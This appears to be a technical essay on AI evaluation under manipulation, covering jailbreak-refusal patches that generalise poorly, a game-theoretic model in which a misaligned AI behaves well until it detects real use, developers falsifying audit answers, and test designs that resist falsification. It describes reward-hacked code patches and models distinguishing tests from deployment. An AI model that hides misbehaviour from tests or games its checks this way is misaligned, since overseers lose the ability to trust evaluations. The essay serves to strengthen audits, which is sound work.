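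Even the slowest of these developers can pass the second test by training on the failed case and the next one in the sequence, which the evaluator will send next. The model then passes while still failing 62 of the 64 cases. An evaluator who instead drew the second case at random would find a failure 97% of the time.

A patch like this can be the developer's best response. Suppose it costs 1, a general repair costs 5, and failing the retest costs $F$. If the evaluator repeats the same case or uses a next case the developer can predict, the patch always passes, so it is cheaper. If the evaluator draws at random from all 64 cases, the patch fails about 97% of the time and its expected cost is $1 + 0.97F$. The general repair is then better once $F$ exceeds about 4.1.

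The evaluator also benefits from transformations that the developer lacks. If the developer could rotate only by multiples of $1/63$, and repairs reached less than $1/4{,}032$ of the circle, none of its rotated copies would fix another case, so the model would fail 64 tests in a row.

Wang and colleagues work out the developer's best strategy against an evaluator who sends the cases in a fixed order, but not the best order for the evaluator. Their figures for the first passed test therefore apply to a rather naive evaluator.

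### Refusals in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models

The game assumes that repairs are local. To test this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, which they repeated to make 1,600 training examples in total. They then gave each model 2,999 other jailbreak prompts and sampled ten replies to each. A larger language model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

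They measured distance by converting every prompt into a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. A test prompt's distance is the straight-line distance from its list to the nearest training prompt's list, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They built the lists in several ways, and the table uses the one that gave the clearest results. The last two columns come from a fitted curve that is flat at short distances, then slopes, then flattens again.

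| | Refusals before fine-tuning | Refusals after | After, near the training prompts | After, far from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% |

On prompts far from the training prompts, Llama and Qwen refused slightly less often than their average before the repair, while Mistral kept much of its improvement. Each model refused at most one of 30 harmless requests, so none had simply learned to refuse everything.

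The overall averages make the repair look better than it was, because Wang and colleagues picked 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts for being close to the training prompts and the other 384 at random. A test set with more distant prompts would have shown a smaller improvement.

They describe refusal and distance as highly correlated but don't report a correlation coefficient. They compare how well different curves predict the refusals, using a score called WAIC that penalises needless flexibility. A difference of 2 points conventionally counts as substantial. Curves that vary with distance beat a flat line by 5,507 points for Llama, 3,667 for Mistral and 5,391 for Qwen. When they averaged the internal activity over all the words in a prompt, the differences fell to 877, 6.7 and 110. They also trained a second version of each model and tested all six with three measures of distance. Refusals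 clearly fell with distance in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

That consistency is more convincing than the size of the scores. The calculation treats the ten replies to a prompt as independent given distance, but some prompts are harder to refuse for other reasons, and ignoring this inflates the differences. It also uses the refusal rate after fine-tuning instead of the increase in that rate, so some of the fall with distance may reflect prompts that the models rarely refused before fine-tuning.

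### How much depends on the circle

The circle is easy to cover because it has only one dimension. If repairs reach just over 0.1 in each direction, five examples cover it. If prompts varied along ten circles and a repair had to be that close on every one, the developer would need nearly 10 million examples. But a model may learn to recognise what a request is for, and the repair would then extend to cases that look far away. The experiments also show refusals declining gradually, so a real repair does not stop abruptly at a fixed distance.

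Wang and colleagues tested whether changes to prompts behave like a mathematical group, using 13 transformations and seven models. A simple rule that rescales and then shifts the list of numbers representing a prompt accounted for 81–90% of the variation. Transformations that undo each other gave nearly opposite shifts in the models' first layer, but often not in later layers. One transformation restores the original text when applied twice, but applying its fitted rule twice restored the original values in only about half of the dimensions. The group is therefore a rough approximation. Wang and colleagues did not test the repeated game on a real model, since each model in their experiments went through only one round of repair.

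The game also assumes that a repaired case stays repaired. An earlier paper, *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022), does not assume this. In its setting, which has no strategic players, testers find a model's errors and developers train the next model on them. If training never leaves errors on the cases it uses, no two models err on the same case, so a majority vote of three models is always right. If training leaves errors on a small share $\delta$ of cases, three rounds guarantee an error of at most the order of $\delta^2$, provided the starting data resemble the real cases closely enough. Further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error, because later models can fail on cases that earlier ones got right. An evaluator should therefore keep old failures in the retest, even though passing them is little evidence that a model will avoid new ones.

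### Larger and newer models

A developer with better methods can make each repair cover more failures. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 variants of each example. They used the variants, which correspond to the developer's copies in the game, to train a filter that screens requests before they reach the main model. The filter cut success rates by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and about 15 for modified versions, so an evaluator with new modifications would still have found some failures.

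Larger model size can also help when an attack changes only slightly. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models with up to about 12 billion parameters, mostly classifiers, to resist one kind of attack. When they changed the attack slightly, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When they changed it a lot, no model kept much.

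How well a patch works on unseen cases also depends on the kind of failure. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training models to decline questions when they would otherwise make up an answer. A Llama model learned to decline 82% of unseen cases for one type of invented answer, but only 33% for another type, where the model's internal activity differed from subject to subject.

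Experiments on more capable models support the same conclusion. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling a test that tempts an AI to act unethically to achieve its goal. Examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct on the test from 22% to 15%, and examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. But this training did not reduce misconduct on separate audits. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing a dilemma, improved the test result as much and led to better results on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak.

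OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of training. Training on documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's answers to closely related questions but made no clear difference to its behaviour as an agent. This is weaker evidence about patches, because OpenAI wasn't repairing failures that a tester had found.

Even strong safeguards can cover only a narrow set of requests. *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took testers about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The testers attribute the difference to the company's investment in the biological area. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. *Introducing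 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack tested, while two other leading models had not.

Newer models will therefore probably generalise more widely from a repair than the three models in Wang and colleagues' experiment did, especially when the training includes reasons or many variants. But nobody has measured how refusals change with distance from the repaired failure in the largest models, so an evaluator can't assume that a given repair generalised widely.

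### What a retest should include

Suppose an evaluator thinks that a general repair and a memorised patch are equally likely. A model with either one would pass a retest on the original cases, so passing doesn't change the odds. Now suppose the evaluator tests a new variant that a generally repaired model refuses 95% of the time and a patched one refuses 22% of the time, as the patched Llama did far from its training prompts. If the model refuses, the probability of a general repair rises to 81%. After three such refusals it is about 99%, if the variants are independent. A variant close to the training prompts would add almost nothing, because the patched Llama refused nearly all of those too.

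Software testing has the same problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines AI-written patches that pass the tests they came with. One patch detected the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. For 55 of 60 patches in one group, an automated tool wrote a new test that the correct fix passed but the patch failed.

An evaluator can choose distant variants only if it knows which examples the developer trained on. OpenAI gave UK AISI unusually deep access for a test of its biosecurity safeguards, including unreleased prototypes and the reasoning of its internal safety monitors, but training examples are not on OpenAI's list of what it shared. An evaluator without those examples can draw variants at random from a broad range and withhold the ones it plans to use again. The developer can use any variant reported as a failure as a training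 example in the next round, and also learns more about the test from it.

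## Different answers for the auditor than for users

A retest with new variants is informative only if the evaluator and the users get the same system. A developer who can recognise the evaluator's queries can answer them differently, and then no number of retests will show what users get.

### Volkswagen and Meta

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that turned their emission controls fully on only during official tests. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software detected a test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's finding that these inputs "precisely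 track the parameters of the federal test procedure".

EPA's routine checks missed Volkswagen's software. The agency tested a few dozen cars a year in its laboratory and picked some of them at random (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). This didn't help, because every affected car could recognise the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring cars on the road. A BMW diesel met its targets in the same road tests. EPA (2015) then warned manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use, and an official said, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are" (Good Morning America, *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*).

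Meta's case is less clear-cut. In 2024, Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, to see how well the company dealt with scams. According to internal documents described by Reuters, in a report republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. The documents describe the aim as making such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". The searches eventually turned up no scams for four days in a row, and Japan did not make Meta verify its advertisers' identities. Meta had estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue.

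Meta replied that it deleted the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so users saw fewer scams. That makes the deletions a real improvement, unlike Volkswagen's software, but they were concentrated where regulators looked. If a platform has 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords find 200 of them, deleting those 200 brings the test result to zero but removes only 2% of the scam ads. Meta also made library searches show only active ads by default, which was closer to falsification because it hid past scams without removing any ad that was still running.

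The European Commission has since looked beyond such searches. Its investigation found millions of scam ads on Meta's platforms, and in December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta's handling of them broke EU law, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the findings.

### When a system can't recognise the test

Both companies had to know what the test looked like. The game in which Kovařík and colleagues give an AI model 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses shows how much depends on this knowledge. In the version where the model can't tell tests from real use, they treat it as having imperfect recall, the game theorist's term for a player who can't remember its earlier moves. The model doesn't know whether it has already passed its tests, so it must misbehave at the same rate $p$ before and after release. If it gains 1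 from each harmful act in real use and nothing from anything else, its expected gain is

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p.$$

The first factor is the chance of passing every test. The model's best rate is $p = 1/1{,}001$, which gives the 37% chance of passing and the roughly ten harmful acts described earlier. With 10,000 tests, the model would lower its rate and still pass about 37% of the time, but it would commit only about one harmful act. More tests therefore limit the harm without making a misaligned model more likely to fail.

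Suppose an aligned model always passes, and the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The table shows what the evaluator can then infer from a pass.

| The misaligned model | Its chance of passing | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves 1% of the time, without any strategy | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
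| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Is certain about 1% of real uses | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Can always tell | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The third row is an example of what Kovařík and colleagues call a smoking gun, an observation that could occur only in real use. If a smoking gun appears in 1% of a model's real uses, the model's best strategy is to behave well until it sees one. It will pass every test, no matter how many the evaluator adds. An evaluator therefore has to remove even rare clues that a system is in real use, as well as clues that it is in a test.

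The player in this game is an AI model, but a developer who writes the rule for when a product misbehaves faces the same calculation. The developer also earns money from an honest product, which gives it a reason to behave well. In the version without clues, if each well-behaved use is worth more than 1/1,001 of a harmful one, the best rate of misbehaviour is zero. This result assumes that a single observed failure blocks the release and that the evaluator recognises every failure it sees.

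### Changing a few answers

An evaluator who sends queries to a company usually cannot make them look like ordinary use. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, therefore analyse a worst case in which the developer knows every audit query and may change its answer to any of them without changing its product. Changing an answer has no downside for the developer unless the evaluator notices, although other models penalise the change itself.

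Their audits concern classifiers, which here give a yes-or-no answer about each person, such as whether to approve a loan. The measure is demographic parity, which requires two groups to receive the positive answer at the same rate. The gap between them is

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group 1}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group 0}),$$

and the developer passes if the size of the gap, $|d|$, is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$. One changed answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so a change has the most effect in the smaller group. If that group has $n_{\min}$ people in the audit, the developer must change at least

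$$m = (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers, rounded up.

Suppose the audit covers 400 people, 200 from each group, and allows the groups' approval rates to differ by up to 25 percentage points. A lender approves 152 people in group 1 (76%) and 100 in group 0 (50%), so it exceeds the limit by one point. If it gives just two false answers out of 400, telling the evaluator that it refused two of the 152 people it approved, group 1's reported rate drops to 75% and the lender passes.

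A disparity is easier to hide when the groups are unbalanced. Hiding a disparity of 0.1 takes 20 changes in the balanced audit, but only four if the smaller group has 40 people.

### Hidden check queries

The evaluator can include some queries whose genuine answers it already has, for instance because it asked them earlier through an ordinary customer's account. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the developer changes its answer to any of them, the evaluator sees the mismatch. With $k$ such check queries in an audit of $n$ queries, of which the developer falsifies $m$, the chance of detection is

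$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k,$$

where $q$ is the probability that a check query looks like any other query to the developer.

For the lender, $m = 2$ and $n = 400$. Even if the check queries are perfectly disguised ($q = 1$), an evaluator who uses 20 of them will catch the lender only about 10% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching it, the evaluator would need to know the genuine answers to 274 of the 400 queries. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in every official test than they did on the road, so $m$ equaled $n$, and one road test of an affected car could reveal the difference.

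Godinot and colleagues also suggest crowdsourcing labels for the check queries. This works less well, because crowdworkers can supply the right answer but not the answer the model gives its users. The models the team trained to predict credit card defaults were right about 82% of the time, so a completely honest developer with such a model would disagree with at least one of 20 correct labels 98% of the time. The evaluator would have to allow for some disagreement, which would make two false answers even harder to spot.

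### Audits that survive a later change

A developer can also answer truthfully and change the system afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of HP printers, which accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and started to reject them after a firmware update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) introduced a guarantee against such changes, called manipulation-proofness. The developer tells the evaluator what kind of model it uses and answers every query truthfully. After the audit, it may switch to any other model of the same kind that gives the same answers to the audit queries. The answers must match because the evaluator could repeat the queries. The audit is manipulation-proof to within $\varepsilon$ if all the models the developer could still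 use have demographic parity gaps within $\varepsilon$ of one another.

A developer that uses a simple kind of model has little room to give users different answers from those it gave the evaluator. Suppose a lender ranks 1,000 applicants by credit score and approves everyone above a single cut-off. An evaluator who asks about the middle applicant, then keeps halving the remaining range, finds the exact cut-off in ten queries. The lender can't then change the cut-off, or any decision, without contradicting one of its answers. Ten queries chosen at random would usually leave many possible cut-offs.

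For more complicated models, the evaluator looks for the queries that rule out the most possibilities. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes one implementation. The evaluator searches for two linear models that fit all the answers so far, one with a high gap and one with a low gap, then asks about a person the two models would treat differently.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show why this stops working for models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. With such a model, the answer about one applicant says nothing about the next. If the audit covers a share $s_1$ of group 1 and $s_0$ of group 0, the gaps of the models that the developer could still use differ by as much as

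$$2 - (s_1 + s_0).$$

The gap runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 2. Auditing a tenth of each group still allows a difference of 1.8. The formula depends only on the share of each group that the evaluator asks about, so choosing individuals carefully can't improve on random sampling. The same is true if the evaluator doesn't know what kind of model the developer uses, since it then can't rule out any pattern of answers.

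Real models can't fit every pattern and still be useful. Godinot and colleagues argue that the conclusion also holds for models that can memorise many arbitrary answers while remaining accurate elsewhere. Their lower bound for that case drops to zero or below when the audit covers the same share of both groups, so their experiments are better evidence. They tried 500 configurations of four types of model on three datasets and audited a random tenth of the data. On two of the datasets, the models best at fitting random labels left nearly the maximum room for manipulation. Linear models left very little on the two larger datasets. The pattern was weaker on the third dataset, about criminal reoffending, where no model fitted random labels well.

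Declaring a model type protects the evaluator only if a model of that type produces every answer. A developer can put a lookup table in front of a linear model, so the table answers the audited cases and the linear model answers everyone else. The combined system can fit any pattern, even if its parts are simple.

### Private knowledge of the right answers

An evaluator can also judge whether a set of answers is believable. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) defines the evaluator's prior as the set of models the evaluator could reasonably expect to see. The evaluator checks that the answers are fair and that a model in this set could have produced them.

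A developer that knows the prior can always pass both checks by giving the answers of a model that is both believable and fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that at least one such model exists, since otherwise the evaluator could fail the developer without an audit. Public benchmarks therefore can't detect this kind of manipulation. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the evaluator collect its own labelled examples and keep them secret. The evaluator then rejects the answers as dishonest if they are farther than a threshold $\tau$ from the labels. A developer that doesn't know the labels does best to start from its real answers and make the smallest change that removes the gap.

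The result depends on $\delta$, the distance between the evaluator's labels and the nearest set of fair answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that honest answers lie within $\tau$ of the labels and are equally likely to be anywhere in that range. With 100 labelled examples, their geometry implies that the evaluator catches the developer about 20% of the time if $\delta$ is a tenth of $\tau$, 75% if $\delta$ is a fifth of $\tau$, and more than 95% if $\delta$ is three-tenths of $\tau$.

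If $\delta$ is zero, the evaluator never catches the developer. The labels themselves are then fair, so removing the gap from the developer's answers also moves them closer to the labels, which makes the false answers more believable than the real ones. A private prior works when the two groups differ in the labelled data and the developer has hidden a difference that the evaluator expected to see. In such a task, however, a perfectly accurate and honest developer would fail the demographic parity test if the difference exceeded the tolerance.

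A lower threshold $\tau$ catches more manipulation, but an honest developer whose model differs from the evaluator's labels may then fall outside it, contrary to the assumption.

### Hiding the audit inside a larger set

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose that the evaluator hide which answers it will use. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The evaluator and the developer agree on a large candidate set of queries.
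2. The developer answers all of them and sends the evaluator a cryptographic digest, which commits it to those answers without revealing them.
3. The evaluator picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers, without the developer learning which ones.

The last step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading one entry of a database without showing the owner which entry. The evaluator encrypts a list that has a 1 for the column it wants and a 0 for every other column. The developer's computer multiplies its table of answers by the encrypted list and sends back a result that only the evaluator can decrypt. One retrieval takes about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one.

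The developer reveals no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters if it wants to keep its model secret. But it no longer knows which answers to falsify, so it has to reduce the gap across the whole candidate set. Godinot and colleagues prove that a developer who wants to pass with probability at least $1-\delta$ (a different $\delta$ from the distance above) can do so by changing

$$\left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

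answers, where $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin, because a random subset may show a larger gap than the whole set does.

Godinot and colleagues emphasise that the number of changed answers rises, but detection depends on the share of answers changed, because a check query exposes the developer only if its answer was changed. The share is $N_{\min}$ divided by the size of the candidate set. If the groups have the same proportions in both sets, this is the same fraction as in the ordinary audit. A candidate set ten times as large therefore makes the developer change ten times as many answers, but only the safety margin raises the share.

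The next table is for the same lender, which has a disparity of 0.01 to hide. The evaluator uses 400 answers and 20 perfectly disguised check queries, and the candidate set has 2,000 people in two equal groups.

| What the lender does | Changed answers | Share | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance that a check query exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies a known audit set | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 100% | 10% |
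| Falsifies the candidate set without a margin | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | about 50% | 10% |
| Adds a margin just large enough for 95% | about 80 of 2,000 | 4% | 95% | 56% |
| Adds the margin in the theorem | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | at least 95% | 90% |

The theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, but the lender can manage with fewer. The third row uses the usual normal approximation for the error in a random sample, and its margin is about a third of the theorem's. The protocol still makes detection far more likely if the lender wants to be nearly sure of passing the fairness test. If the lender accepts even odds of passing, hiding the audit set does nothing to expose its false answers, though the lender now fails the test half the time.

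The uncertainty that forces a dishonest developer to overcorrect also affects honest developers. An honest lender whose true gap is 20 points, well inside the tolerance of 25, would fail about 12% of these audits because of unlucky samples. A larger audit set would reduce these errors, but it would also reduce the margin a dishonest lender needs.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with an audit set half the size of the candidate set. They set the tolerance at half of each model's gap. In the credit card data, hiding the excess gap between men and women took 38 changes out of 6,750 in an ordinary audit and 152 out of 13,500 with the protocol. The protocol doubled the share of changes from 0.56% to 1.13%, and raised the chance of detection with 20 check queries from 8.6% to 16.6%.

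The doubling follows from how Godinot and colleagues chose the tolerance. In all seven cases the theorem's margin was larger than the tolerance, so the developer could not reach the target gap, and the researchers had it remove the gap entirely. Closing the whole gap instead of half of it doubles the share of answers changed, whatever the size of the candidate set. The highest chance of detection was 90%, for race in the reoffending data with 50 check queries, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit. The lowest with 50 check queries was 2.8%, in a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates.

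The protocol also can't detect special treatment of the whole candidate set. A developer could run a fair model on all the candidates and an unfair one on its customers, and it would pass however secret the subset was. Only check queries drawn from the real service could expose this. Volkswagen's software similarly cut emissions throughout the official test, so hiding which minutes counted would not have caught it.

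### From loan decisions to language models

The formula for the minimum number of changes is easy to apply to a safety test that measures a rate. Suppose an evaluator sends a language model 400 harmful requests and allows it to comply with 1% of them. A developer whose model complies with 2% must replace four answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues expect their method to extend to any measure for which they can calculate how much one answer changes the result.

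Check queries do worse against rare failures, which matter most in safety testing. If a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 requests and the developer hides every case from the auditor, 20 check queries have about a 2% chance of detecting the concealment. A 90% chance requires about 2,300 queries. An evaluator who could send that many requests through ordinary accounts could run the whole test that way, and would probably find the dangerous answers directly.

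Language models also give varying answers to the same request, so a single mismatch between what the evaluator and users see could be due to chance. Suppose a model refuses a request every time for the evaluator but 90% of the time for users. An evaluator using an ordinary account would have to repeat the request about 30 times to have a 96% chance of seeing the model comply at least once. The evaluator would also have to repeat it many times in the official test to show that the difference wasn't chance.

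The impossibility result for flexible models probably applies even more strongly to large language models. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved it for classifiers with a limited set of possible inputs and did not test language models. But large language models can memorise a great deal, and their developers can add filters that treat particular requests or accounts differently. I therefore don't expect a clever choice of queries to protect an evaluator who knows nothing else about the system.

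A private prior helps less with most safety tests than with fairness audits. The evaluator knows what a safe answer looks like, and a developer who falsifies the test supplies that answer. This is the case where $\delta$ is zero and the false answers look more believable than the real ones. Tests of dangerous abilities are an exception. If a model does very well in university-level biology but fails simple questions about pathogens, the evaluator has reason to suspect a hidden ability, although the developer may instead have openly trained the model to refuse or removed the knowledge.

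A more practical problem with the oblivious protocol is that the developer sees every candidate query in advance. This is harmless in a loan audit, where the applicants' details aren't secret. In a jailbreak test, the developer could patch the model against every candidate before answering, and the evaluator would have revealed its unpublished attacks. The protocol also needs a complete list of queries at the start, but testers who try to jailbreak a model or watch it work as an agent choose each step after seeing the last answer. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues mention an alternative in which the developer runs the model on encrypted queries that it can't read. This would keep the attacks secret, but it needs so much extra computation, even for much simpler networks, that they consider it impractical for now.

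Before release, an evaluator has no ordinary users to compare its results with. It can make its requests resemble real ones and send them through accounts that the developer can't link to it, if the developer allows that. After release, it can buy ordinary access and repeat part of the test, as the researchers in West Virginia did on the road. A difference in results might have an innocent cause, because developers often update models and safeguards after testing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. To tell an update from a version made specially for it, the evaluator needs a record of which version it tested and which versions users received afterwards.

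## Designing a test that can be manipulated at a cost

In Godinot and colleagues' audits, the developer could change any answer at no cost and risked only detection. Economists have studied tests in which falsification has a cost that rises with the size of the lie. Their papers are about car makers, banks, borrowers and job candidates, not AI, so this section replaces terms such as "receiver" and "agent" with "evaluator" and "developer".

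### Raising the bar

Suppose the true safety of AI systems is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and systems above 0.5 deserve approval. Passing the test is worth 1 to a developer. Inflating a score by $x$ costs $5x$, so no developer will inflate by more than 0.2.

If the evaluator sets the bar at 0.5, every system with a true score above 0.3 passes, and two in seven of those should fail. If it sets the bar at 0.7, lifting a score from below 0.5 to the bar costs more than passing is worth, so the evaluator passes every system that should pass and no others, even though two-fifths of the passing scores are false.

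Developers with systems between 0.5 and 0.7 bear the cost of the higher bar. They deserve approval but must still inflate their scores to pass, by an average of 0.1, at an average cost of 0.5 each. They make up a fifth of all developers, so the expected cost across all developers is 0.1. Total spending is the same when the bar is at 0.5, but then the developers between 0.3 and 0.5 spend it on approvals they shouldn't get. A developer with a system at 0.6 who refuses to inflate its score fails the higher bar.

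The method works only if the passing score can be set far enough above the standard. If inflating a score by $x$ costs only $1.5x$, a developer will inflate by up to two-thirds, so even a passing score of 1, the maximum, lets through every system whose true score is above 1/3. Systems that pass despite falling below the standard then make up 17% of all systems.

### Productive falsification

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test for problems of this kind, without assuming that it has a simple bar. In their model, a test is a function $\tau(t)$, the probability of approval for a system that appears to have safety $t$. A falsification strategy specifies, for each true level $s$, which level $t$ the developer presents, possibly at random. Presenting $s$ as $t$ costs $\gamma c(t|s)$, where $c$ grows with the distance between the two levels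 and $\gamma$ scales all the costs up or down. The evaluator announces $\tau$, and the developer then secretly chooses $t$ to maximise

$$\tau(t) - \gamma c(t|s).$$

The evaluator's payoff is true safety minus its standard if it approves, and zero if it rejects.

The best test has a top approval probability $p$ and an operational standard $\hat s$, which is usually higher than the real one:

$$\tau(s) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } s \ge \hat s,\\ \max\{p - \gamma c(\hat s|s),\ 0\} & \text{if } s < \hat s. \end{cases}$$

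A developer below $\hat s$ with some chance of approval does equally well by being honest or by falsifying up to $\hat s$. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that indifferent developers do what the evaluator prefers, so deserving developers falsify and undeserving ones don't. The evaluator can also lower the chance of approval at deserving developers' honest scores, so that they strictly prefer to falsify.

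In the example where inflating costs $1.5x$, the operational standard is 1. An honest developer just below 0.5 passes about 25% of the time, and this chance falls to zero at 1/3. These chances are just high enough to stop undeserving developers from inflating. Undeserving systems that pass fall from 17% to 2% of all systems, and every deserving system still passes.

Perez-Richet and Skreta call falsification productive when it raises deserving systems' chance of approval and leaves undeserving systems' chance unchanged. They prove that every optimal test induces productive falsification. Approving anything that appears to be at 0.5 would spare deserving developers the expense, but it would also shorten the distance that undeserving developers have to cover. A higher standard works because reaching it costs more from 0.4 than from 0.6.

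The revelation principle, a standard result in economics, lets a designer consider only rules under which everyone tells the truth. It fails here because how much someone loses by lying depends on what the truth is.

The evaluator's loss compared with facing an honest developer depends on $\gamma$. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's examples, safety is spread evenly from −3 to 2, the real standard is 0, and moving up a distance $d$ costs $\gamma d/(1+d)$. The table shows each side's payoff in this example, calculated from their formulas, as a percentage of what it would get if falsification were impossible.

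| Cost scale $\gamma$ | Deserving systems approved | Evaluator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 100% | 96% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 32% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 69% |

When $\gamma$ is 1, the evaluator rejects even the safest systems a fifth of the time, because approving them more often would lead developers of very unsafe systems to imitate them. When $\gamma$ is 1.5 or higher, the evaluator loses nothing, but at 1.5 the cost of falsifying takes about two-thirds of the developer's honest payoff. Making falsification more expensive always helps the evaluator until it reaches the perfect result. The average developer does worse as $\gamma$ rises from 1.25 to 1.5, because undeserving systems lose their chance of approval and deserving developers spend more on falsification. If falsification is free, the evaluator learns nothing from the test.

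### Detecting falsification

The results so far assume that the developer falsifies in secret. Perez-Richet and Skreta also analyse an evaluator who can see how often the developer falsifies, and find that this evaluator should use more than two grades.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 systems are safe and falsification is free. Approving a safe system gains the evaluator 1, and approving an unsafe one loses it 1. If it can't detect falsification, it does best to reject everything. If it can, it could use a test with three grades:

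- A safe system gets a clear pass two-thirds of the time and a borderline grade otherwise.
- An unsafe system gets a borderline grade one time in seven and fails otherwise.

With an honest developer, the borderline group contains 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, so the evaluator is barely willing to approve it. If the developer passes off any unsafe systems as safe, the group becomes mostly unsafe, and the evaluator rejects all of it. Falsifying can win the developer at most 400 approvals, the same number it gets by being honest. The evaluator's net gain is 200, compared with 300 if falsification were impossible.

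The best test of this kind has a continuous range of passing grades. When systems have only two possible levels of safety, this test gives the evaluator at least half of its honest payoff, even if falsification is free. An evaluator that could commit to rejecting any developer it saw falsifying would get the full 300, but it would have to be willing to reject safe systems.

### Giving manipulable evidence less weight

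Computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification, in which an algorithm sorts people into classes and people can change their recorded features to get into a better one (e.g. Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, 2016). *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) groups this work with models in which it can help to commit to a threshold that looks wrong after the fact. A bar of 0.7 for a standard of 0.5 is one such threshold.

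A different remedy applies when the evaluator gives a rating on a scale and wants it to be accurate. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the developer's observed score as

$$x = \eta + m\beta a,$$

where $\eta$ is true quality, $\beta$ is the weight the evaluator puts on the score, $a$ is the developer's gaming ability, and $m$ measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The rating is $\beta x$ plus a constant. If every developer had the same gaming ability, the evaluator could subtract the inflation and lose nothing. But abilities differ and the evaluator can't see them, so a high score may reflect either quality or skill at gaming. The more weight the evaluator gives the score, the more developers game it and the less it reveals about quality.

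If $m$ is 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the average squared error of the rating is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the second is the error from gaming. Ignoring the score gives an error of 1, and so does taking it at face value ($\beta = 1$), even if the evaluator corrects for average inflation.

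If an evaluator keeps re-estimating the weight it puts on scores while developers keep adapting, the weight settles at 0.68 and the error at 0.318. Committing to the best weight, 0.59, lowers the error to 0.289. Frankel and Kartik explain that at 0.68 the evaluator is already making the best use of the scores it sees, so a slightly lower weight directly adds almost no error, but even that small change reduces gaming.

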